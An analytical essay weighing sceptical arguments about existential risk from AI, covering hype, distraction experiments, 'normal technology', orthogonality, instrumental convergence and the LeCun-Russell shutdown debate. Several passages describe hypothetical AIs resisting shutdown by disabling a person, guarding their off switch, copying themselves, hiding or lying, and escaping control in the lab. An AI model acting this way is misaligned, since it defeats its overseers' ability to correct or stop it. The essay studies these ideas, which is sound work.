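### Is the talk hype that serves AI companies?

Bender and Hanna describe "AI" as a marketing term for quite different products, and language models as machines that produce plausible text without understanding it. In their view, people who promise paradise and people who warn of extinction make the same mistake of assuming that the companies are building something enormously powerful. Investors and governments hear that the product is astonishing, while fewer people ask whose work it was trained on, who loses a job to it and who is harmed when it fails.

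This argument is most convincing when it is about testimony. The public learns much of what it knows about future AI from people who will become richer if the public believes them, so it should give their claims less weight. That applies to the previous forecasts by heads of AI companies and to Schmidt's.

But Yampolskiy argues that people in the industry also have a motive to deny the danger, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes, because admitting it would invite regulation. A company might exaggerate its product to attract investors and play down the risks to avoid new laws. If somebody gains from a statement, that is a reason to look for other evidence, but not to think the statement false. And in 1965, long before there was an industry with chatbots to sell, Good was already writing about machines that might escape control.

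Sceptics who dismiss the warnings as hype also claim that talk of extinction brings in money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence for this. Investment in generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have attracted investors and alarmed other people at the same time. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so Bender and Hanna could fairly point to an interest here too, though the argument is still a good one.

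Checking particular claims is more useful than deciding whether AI in general is hype. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, includes a May 2026 piece that examines whether Google's agents really built an operating system for $916 and argues for independent evaluation. Bender and Hanna's complaints about who controls AI and who pays for it don't depend on which claims pass such checks, and would be more pressing if AI turned out to be as powerful as advertised.

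President Trump is the best-known person to have dismissed the fears recently. In September 2026 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported later that month that he still opposed "robust regulation".

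### Does it distract from present harms?

Floridi's last argument is that the subject is "irresponsibly distracting". He calls it a worry for people in rich countries, and in 2022 he added that it was immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios while 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water. Other critics are more concerned about the harm AI already does through biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

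Even if this is right, it doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible, remote or safe, because a real danger can also take attention away from other things. Whether it deserves the attention depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be, so Floridi's last argument relies on his earlier ones. If superintelligence is as likely as Russell's teapot, every hour spent on it is wasted. If there is a 5 percent chance of it in our lifetimes, some people should work on it, though most should still work on other things.

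Whether talk of existential risk actually distracts anyone from present harms is also a factual question. Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument that it does in two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI does today. They point out that neither premise is obvious. More money for AI could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones. Executives did sign the best-known public statement on extinction, but so did many academics and others with no products to sell.

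*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of distraction so far. It reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose one afterwards to fit the results.

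Headlines about extinction made people take extinction more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen, and on the whole they didn't:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
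|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (5-point scale) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their likelihood (10-point scale) | Up 0.36, not significant after correction | No clear effect (up 0.07) |
| Their impact (10-point scale) | Down 0.42, just short of significance after correction | No clear effect (up 0.11) |

The correction allows for the number of hypotheses tested, since testing many will make some results look impressive by chance. The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Judging from the published figures, that experiment makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

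So reading about extinction doesn't seem to stop people caring about bias or job losses, at least straight after they have read a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi did not test what months of such headlines would do. Their participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave the question open for funding and regulation. Critics should now focus on funding and regulation, where they would need to show that money or legislative time had moved away from documented harms.

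### Will AI spread like other technologies?

Of the sceptics' positions, Narayanan and Kapoor's depends least on AI being weak. They set it out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" describes technologies like electricity and the internet. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says "we're not AI skeptics" and calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about. But he and Kapoor reject most of what believers expect. They think AI's effects will take decades to arrive and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

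Sceptics who expect AI's effects to take decades separate the stages between a discovery and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and whole industries then reorganise around them. Only the invention happens in an AI laboratory. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings, production lines and workers' jobs. Learning by practice is also slow where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because they could not safely learn by trial and error on the road.

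Employment figures support the sceptics so far, and believers have a poor record of forecasting job losses. Narayanan recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI and now a prominent believer in its dangers, predicted about ten years ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. There are now more radiologists than before. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although machines could translate almost as well as people nearly a decade ago.

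Narayanan explains the survival of software engineers in a similar way. He estimates that they spent only about a third of their time writing and fixing code, and the rest deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If so, an AI that did all the coding instantly would make an engineer only one and a half times as productive. This is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate that coding agents more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers got done. Both estimates could be right only if the researchers do more coding than ordinary engineers, or have shifted their time to work that AI speeds up.

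Reliability is another obstacle. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, so you can safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30 percent of the time, which makes it useless for work that nobody checks. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes consistency and a model's ability to recognise its own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

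Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against superintelligence is more ambitious. They say the important thing is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people get it from tools and knowledge rather than from better brains. A modern person with a computer would look superintelligent to someone from the distant past. They see AI as one more tool, so they think AI alone should be compared with people who use AI. They expect people with AI to keep up with AI alone in nearly every area, partly because many tasks have limits that no intelligence can get past. For example, nobody will ever predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors grow too fast.

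Narayanan and Kapoor admit that chess is an exception. A person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. So the disagreement is about how many activities will turn out to be like chess. Narayanan and Kapoor think few will. As tests, they predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These are good predictions because better AI could refute them, but they are a little vague, since the essay leaves unclear how big a lead would count as meaningful.

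Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could tell us whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the matter. Astronomers kept measuring because 2 percent was too high to ignore, so the comparison doesn't favour doing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research, along with defences that would help however AI develops, such as better cybersecurity. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because they fear this would concentrate power. Their analysis leaves out military AI, which is a large omission.

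Narayanan has changed his emphasis since 2025. The original essay described a gradual increase in automated AI research as more likely than a single moment when self-improvement arrives. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, he said that recursive self-improvement was achievable in the lab, and that his framework holds "unless and until" something like it causes a break with the past. He still isn't worried about it. In his view, self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence are four different things, and none automatically leads to the others. A cancer drug designed by a superintelligence would still have to go through clinical trials, which often take ten to fifteen years.

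He also doubts that AI can take over the creative part of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a way to test this. Agents receive the central question of a good unpublished research paper, and the paper's authors grade what they produce. Because the paper is unpublished, the agents can't look up the answer, and the judges have already thought about the problem for months. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in an August essay that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, but their evidence comes from only two papers.

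In the July talk, Narayanan said language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great moments of scientific insight, except perhaps in a few narrow cases such as problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He expects AI to do best at work whose results are easy to check. He presents his doubts about its creativity as hypotheses that still need testing.

People object to the word "normal" from both sides. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the view is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Watters (2026), a long-standing critic of AI in schools, also rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion, said that something on the scale of electricity still sounded fairly abnormal to him. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, and *A guide to understanding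 AI as normal technology* (2025) admits that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Narayanan was still arguing for the view in October 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

The more serious problem is that slow adoption protects us from only some dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. This is plausible for unemployment, since AI can't replace workers in an office that doesn't use it, but much less plausible for loss of control. The company that builds an AI uses it first, often to write code and run experiments on its own computers, and a system that escaped control there could do harm before any other business had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would give a system important work until it had behaved well in less important work. Sensible organisations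 treat new employees this way, and it works as long as behaviour in the early jobs predicts behaviour in the later ones.

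## Must a machine be malicious to cause a catastrophe?

Some sceptics think it hardly matters how clever machines become, because a clever machine would have no reason to turn on us. Their argument goes like this:

1. A machine would destroy humanity only if it wanted to.
2. It would want to only if it had hostile or domineering drives.
3. Such drives come from evolution, and machines didn't evolve, so they won't have them.
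4. Therefore machines won't destroy humanity.

Brooks made a similar argument in his Robohub essay. He called intent and an understanding of human goals "keys to being evil towards humans", and thought that no machine of 2014 had either. His example was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. It finds its way round furniture that has moved and circles over a dirty patch until the patch is clean, but it doesn't know that people exist and treats a person in its path like any other obstacle. Brooks's version of the third premise is weaker than the one above, since he thinks only that machines with such drives are a long way off.

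The part about evolution comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker. In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that compares the fear of all-powerful machines to a religion. The commenters included Brooks, Pinker and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley. Pinker wrote, in a comment MIRI quotes, that such fears "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He acknowledged that despots and serial killers exist, but wrote that natural selection produced them in one species of primate. Pinker repeated the point almost word for word in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made much the same argument.

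Pinker is right that being good at solving problems doesn't make anyone want to rule the world. But the argument also relies on its first two premises, and whether they are true depends on what it means for a machine to "want" to destroy us.

### Four ways to cause harm

Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a restatement from 2019, mentions an AI that has to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level and floods a town in the process. The AI could do this in four ways:

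| How the harm comes about | Why the AI floods the town |
|---|---|
| As an end in itself | It wants the people there to drown |
| As a means | The people there are about to change its settings |
| As a foreseen side effect | Opening the gates corrects the water level, and its goal gives the people no weight |
| As an unforeseen side effect | Its map of the valley leaves out the town |

Only the first of the four cases involves malice. A court would want to know which one happened to decide how much blame someone deserves, but the water is equally deep in all four.

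No single meaning of "wanted to" makes both premises true. If it means wanting people dead for its own sake, the first premise is false as long as harm of any of the other kinds can be catastrophic. If it only means choosing an action that the machine knows will kill people, the first premise is more plausible, though accidents are still an exception. But then the second premise is false, because the AI in the third row knowingly opens the gates without any hostility.

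This refutes the argument, but it doesn't show that machines are dangerous. Anyone who believes they are dangerous still has to explain why harm without malice might threaten everybody, when most side effects are small and people usually notice and correct them.

### The reply from indifference

Believers usually reply that the danger they have in mind is indifference, not malice. According to Eden, nearly all serious accounts of the singularity reject the idea of a robot uprising, and critics who attack that idea are attacking film plots. He illustrates indifference with the way people treat animals. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because anyone wants to enslave pigs. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without meaning to, and builders who destroy an anthill to make way for a motorway have nothing against ants.

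In these examples, the anthill's destruction is a side effect, but farmers and hunters harm animals as a means to something they want. Eden adds that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the cleverer side may be. That is doubtful, since people are far cleverer than wolves but, unlike wolves, set up nature reserves to protect other species.

MIRI compares a dangerous AI to an invasive species, which can wipe out its competitors without hating them if it is good at seizing limited resources. Pinker could fairly object that farmers, hunters and invasive species are all products of natural selection, while machines, he says, are not. MIRI grants that a machine needn't make decisions the way an animal does, and uses the comparison mainly to stop people picturing a human villain. These examples show that a species can do enormous harm without hatred, but they are poor evidence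 that a machine would.

In MIRI's other example, you are trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, steers a robotic knight that can crush you. You would want to know which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so. Whether it bore you any ill will would make no difference to your chances.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

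In a comment on Edge that MIRI quotes, Russell explained why indifference could do so much damage. His concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions." A high-quality decision scores well on whatever objective the system has. Russell argued that if the objective depends on only some of the things the system can change, the best-scoring decision will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something we care about.

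Suppose, for example, that an AI divides 100 units of water between a factory and some farms. The factory makes 10√*x* crates of goods from *x* units of water, and the farms grow 10√*x* tonnes of crops from *x* units, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The AI's objective counts only the crates.

| Water for the factory | Water for the farms | Crates of goods | Tonnes of crops |
|---|---|---|---|
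| 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 |
| 80 | 20 | 89 | 45 |
| 99 | 1 | 99.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The highest-scoring division gives the farms no water, because moving any of their water to the factory raises the score. Moving the last unit destroys ten tonnes of crops to produce half a crate more at the factory, but only the factory's output counts towards the score. The AI is not hostile to the farmers, and it may know that they will be ruined.

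Mentioning the farms in the objective doesn't necessarily save them. If the designer values a tonne of crops at a tenth of a crate, when people value the two equally, the division that scores best leaves the farms about one unit of water instead of fifty. A rule that reserves 40 units for the farms works better, but the factory then gets the other 60, and a town that drinks from the same supply gets nothing unless the designer accounted for it too.

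The harm also grows with the system's ability. If the pipes could carry only 70 units to the factory, the farms would keep 30, and the designer might conclude that the objective was safe. With better pipes, the same objective would ruin the farms. This is why believers worry more about capable systems than about weak ones with the same flaws.

Russell wrote only "often", and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* notes that his claim isn't obviously true when variables need only reach plausible values. If the factory had to make just 60 crates, it would need 36 units of water, and the AI would have no reason to touch the rest. But if the supply is unreliable and the AI must maximise the chance of making 60 crates, it again has a reason to take all the water, because each extra unit in storage makes a shortage less likely.

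The example also depends on the factory and the farms sharing one water supply, since the AI could otherwise pursue its goal without affecting the farms. For Russell's point to support a fear of extinction, a machine pursuing its goal would have to compete with people for something everyone needs, such as land or energy, and be able to take it. The water example shows how harm follows under those conditions, but not how likely they are.

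### Would anyone build such a thing?

Pinker also argues against the scenario in which a machine causes a catastrophe as a side effect, without malice. In his 2019 essay he calls the stories about dams and paperclips "self-refuting". They require people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. They also require an AI clever enough to rearrange matter, yet so stupid that it misunderstands what people meant. He argues that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends.

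Pinker's point about stupidity doesn't work against Russell, because the AI in the water example has misunderstood nothing. It could predict the crop failure accurately and explain why its designers would be horrified, and it would still send the water to the factory, because its objective gives no weight to the crops or the designers' reaction. Pinker himself insists that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and by the same reasoning an AI can know what people want without wanting it too.

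Pinker's point about testing is much better. Engineers do test machines, and in advanced societies they and their governments have learned enough from accidents to cut deaths in industry, transport and the home by more than 95 percent since the early twentieth century. In his 2015 answer, Pinker expected AI to develop slowly enough for people to keep correcting it, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage." His argument, like Clara Collier's objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, depends on gradual progress. He called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow", which few people would say now.

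Even careful industries don't always test what they switch on. The standard example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. Its automated router, a program that sent customers' orders to the stock market, contained an old function that nobody meant to use any more. According to the SEC, the American financial regulator, the firm made a mistake when installing new code in the router in late July 2012. On the morning of 1 August, some orders triggered the old function, which had no working check for whether an order had already been filled and so kept sending more orders.

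In 45 minutes the router sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212. MIRI puts the loss at $440 million, nearly $10 million a minute, and the SEC's later figure was more than $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. The router had no malice towards Knight and no concept of the company. The loss was an unforeseen side effect, and it happened in a regulated business with a great deal of money at stake.

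The Knight Capital failure was also far from a catastrophe. Knight stopped the orders within the hour, and the router did nothing to prevent this. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* recounts that investors then rescued the firm, which later merged with another. The regulator fined Knight, which fits Pinker's picture of a society that learns from accidents, though the fine came after Knight had lost the money.

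MIRI says Bostrom's argument makes three assumptions: faulty code can do real damage, someone can build a program that plans as well in the world at large as Deep Blue does on a chessboard, and a fault in such a program's goals need not stop it from planning well. The Knight Capital failure is excellent evidence for the first assumption. But the company's router didn't make plans, so its failure is no evidence for the second assumption and very little for the third.

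### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

A plan is separate from the purpose it serves. Bostrom (2012) generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* as the orthogonality thesis, arguing that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can be far along one axis and anywhere on the other.

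A weak chess program and a strong one have the same goal, so intelligence can vary while the goal stays fixed. The goal can vary too, since a strong program would use all its skill to lose if a programmer reversed its scoring. The word "almost" allows for odd cases, such as an agent whose goal is to be stupid, which couldn't stay intelligent for long if it succeeded.

Pinker accepts a very similar thesis. He writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", and MIRI agrees. He concludes that a superintelligent machine needn't want to dominate us, but he doesn't mention that, by the same reasoning, it needn't be kind or care whether we live.

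Believers can also overuse the orthogonality thesis. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that people slide from the modest claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal to the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other. The complaint is fair. If the usual ways of making AI intelligent also tended to make it considerate, an indifferent superintelligence would be possible but rare. The modest claim rebuts the view that a superintelligence *must* be good, but how likely it is to be indifferent depends on how people build and train these systems.

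### Would a superintelligence think better of its goals?

Vincent Müller, who ran the survey of experts with Bostrom, doubts that the orthogonality thesis can support the case for extinction risk. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce that case to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

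They argue that an AI would need general intelligence like ours, but more of it, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a given goal. General intelligence also lets people ask whether a goal is worth having, and sometimes change it. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win. A superintelligence should be at least as capable of reconsidering its goals.

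Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligent Go program. Believers expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that the program would reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

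In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could, and sometimes would, reflect on its goals, but he expects it to keep them. If a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considered protecting ecosystems instead, it could compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its original goal.

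The machine can therefore consider the idea that killing everyone is bad, all else being equal. It won't accept the idea, because killing everyone is neither good nor bad by its own measure if the number of paperclips stays the same. Häggström does allow that the machine would change its goal in exceptional cases. Suppose a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopted conservation as its goal, and promised to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The machine would then change its goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

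This is a good answer for a machine with one fixed goal, but Häggström concedes that it is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have such a stable goal. People mostly change their minds by weighing one thing they care about against another, and an AI with a jumble of goals might do the same.

Häggström also writes that Müller and Cannon are right only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. If all three hold, the paperclip machine would reform itself. Häggström thinks this is unlikely but possible, and that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even a reformed machine might not be safe for us. Bostrom considered that the true morality might be to create as much pleasure as possible, in which case a perfectly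 moral superintelligence might replace us with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

If a superintelligence can use reasoning to reject a harmful goal, it may also be able to reject a harmless one the same way, even one that its makers carefully gave it.

Müller and Cannon don't defend the argument from malice. They accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that such an AI would be a superintelligence.

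### How much comfort is there in the absence of malice?

Sceptics are right that nobody has given a good reason to expect a machine to start hating people just because it has become clever. This matters because a malicious machine would be worse than an indifferent one. The AI in the water example would leave a farmer's private well alone unless the factory could use the water, whereas an AI that hated farmers would poison it. An AI that wanted everyone dead would also look for survivors, but a side effect kills everyone only if it destroys something everyone needs, or if the goal behind it has no natural stopping point, like making as many paperclips as possible.

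Malice could also come from people. Yampolskiy considers this the strongest argument against the sceptics, since nothing seems able to stop someone from building a dangerous AI on purpose. Pinker answers that an evil genius would have to recruit a team of brilliant, loyal and perfectly discreet accomplices, and that the plot would have to survive every blunder and betrayal. His answer is less reassuring now than it was in 2015, because a plotter needs fewer accomplices as AI agents become able to do more of the work, and an agent may be less likely than a person to back out and report the plot.

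An indifferent machine should also be easier to correct than a hostile one, because it has no wish to defeat us, but if it can plan, it could still have a reason to resist being switched off. It could predict that the factory will make fewer crates if somebody switches it off. Knight's router did nothing to stay on, but it couldn't plan.

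## Why might a machine with a harmless goal harm people on purpose?

A planning machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can rarely achieve anything once it is off. Money, computing power and information are also useful for nearly any goal. So a machine with a harmless goal might harm people deliberately, though without malice, because they were keeping it from something useful. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means.

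The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the idea of instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a goal-seeking system will have unless its designers counteract it. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. If the orthogonality thesis is right, we can't infer a machine's final goal from its intelligence, but instrumental convergence may still let us predict some of its behaviour.

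Self-preservation is the most obvious of the means Omohundro, Bostrom and others have proposed. Another is keeping one's final goal, as Häggström expects his paperclip machine to do. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also lists gaining resources and information, thinking better and keeping options open. He observes that many if not all of these are ways of having power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

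Bostrom's definition of a convergent means combines two claims: that having it would raise an agent's chance of reaching a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the first claim gives only weak support to the second. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim than Bostrom's second, that machines would pursue power so far that humanity lost control for good.

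Whether a machine would rob the bank therefore depends on what else its goals include. Russell and LeCun argued about this in public in 2019.

### The coffee machine

In September 2019 *Scientific American* published "Don't Fear the Terminator", by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun, who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist. Like Pinker, they argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, "any more than horns do." LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread.

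A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist any attempt to shut it down, because a shutdown would stop it making money. Russell then reduced the point to a toy problem in which a machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the machine off, and the machine has a button that switches off the person. Russell wrote that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person will interfere.

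Russell gave no numbers, but suppose the coffee is worth *R* = 1 and there is a probability *p* = 0.01 that the person switches the machine off before the coffee arrives.

- If the machine leaves the person alone, it expects (1 − *p*)*R* = 0.99.
- If it presses the button, it expects *R* = 1.

Pressing is better by *pR*, or 0.01. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the machine's objective weighs against it. The machine harms the person as a means to an end, and as Russell put it, it has "no hatred, no desire for power", and no built-in survival instinct.

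LeCun replied that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. He compared Russell's argument to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" One possible safeguard is a penalty *c*, subtracted whenever the machine harms someone. Pressing the button is then worth *R* − *c*, so the machine presses only if *R* − *c* is more than (1 − *p*)*R*, or equivalently if *pR* is more than *c*. With a penalty of 0.05, pressing is worth 0.95 and leaving the person alone is still worth 0.99, so the machine doesn't press.

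This fully answers the example. LeCun was also right that the machine has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. But the size of the penalty needed depends on how much is at stake. Suppose the machine's task is to bring a cup every morning for a year, and each morning there is a 1 percent chance that the person will switch it off for good before it delivers. If it leaves the person alone, it will deliver about 96 cups on average. If it disables the person on the first morning, it will deliver 365. Disabling the person therefore gains about 269 cups, and a penalty worth a twentieth of a cup would not change the machine's choice. The designer could set a much higher penalty, but would have to know beforehand how high the stakes could get.

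A bigger difficulty is that a penalty covers only the behaviour it describes. Zador doubted that killing people would ever be the best plan. If the robot were not all-powerful, people would retaliate, and if it were, it could just as well put an impenetrable force field round its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is also something we are trying to avoid. Adding Zador's force field to the original one-cup example shows why:

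| What the machine does | Value with no penalty | Value with a penalty of 0.05 for harming the person |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disables the person | 1 | 0.95 |
| Puts a force field round the switch | 1 | 1 |

The penalty protects the person but still leaves the machine beyond anyone's control. If the designer penalises force fields too, the machine might hide, copy itself to another computer, or lie about what it is doing. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to write each one into an objective. Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and installing it. He wanted machines to be uncertain about what people value, and to leave alone anything if they were unsure of its value to people. Such a machine would treat someone reaching for its off switch as evidence that the person didn't want the coffee.

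### Can people fix the objective later?

LeCun wanted designers to be able to add terms to a machine's objective whenever it behaved badly, much as societies pass laws to restrain companies, so that they wouldn't have to foresee every problem. He argued that machines should be easier to restrain than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas laws can only deter people with the threat of punishment. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks when the bad effects became clear.

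Russell said this proved his point. Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours a day, and corrected it only afterwards. He also denied LeCun's claim that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be designed as one. Nobody set up fossil-fuel companies to damage the climate, he wrote, but they pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades ago and outmanoeuvred the people who tried to stop them.

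Facebook's engineers could replace their ranking system's objective because the system did nothing to keep it. The oil companies could plan, and they fought rules that would have changed their incentives. A planning machine would be more like the oil companies. If its goal were to fetch coffee, being given a new goal would stop it from doing so, just as being switched off would. LeCun's method works as long as the machine can't interfere with it or has no reason to. That makes it a good method for weak systems, but using it on stronger ones means assuming that this condition holds, which is part of what Russell doubted.

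LeCun also argued that if the safeguards failed, a second machine built only to neutralise the first would beat it every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, who had recently shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, thought Russell was worried that the guard machines would have weapons and could go wrong too. Bengio also warned that when one AI system learns to judge another, its judgements tend to be biased. LeCun's claim about specialised machines is also doubtful because a guard has to cope with whatever a general machine invents, so it can't be very specialised.

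Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining 0.1 percent risk. But nobody in the thread had given any reason to think the chance was that high.

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student trying to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence, thought the whole debate was confused. Russell had described one task in which harming a person was the best plan, and his opponents had replied that one could easily change the task or that the plan was unlikely to be best in practice. In Turner's view, they should have asked how likely it was that seeking power would be the best plan in a given environment, across a range of objectives a machine might have there. Russell's example shows that a harmless goal can lead to deliberate harm, and LeCun's penalty shows that it need not, but single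 examples like these can't establish that probability.

LeCun argued that instrumental goals must be weak compared with built-in ones, because orangutans are intelligent but don't try to dominate. Turner accepted that orangutans are some evidence that intelligent agents needn't seek power. But he said they don't show that instrumental goals are weak in general, since the machines we build may not think like orangutans.

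### How common are goals that favour power?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer this question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, the agent does best under most possible objectives by keeping its options open, and so by avoiding shutdown.

A small case shows how the proof works. A machine can either shut down for good or enter a room, where it can settle permanently in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to "off", A and B, and "off" gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the machine does best by staying on. If the room has *n* states to settle in, staying on is best in *n* out of every *n* + 1 cases, because "off" is only one of the *n* + 1 options.

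Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the reward an agent could expect from there, averaged over the objectives it might have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

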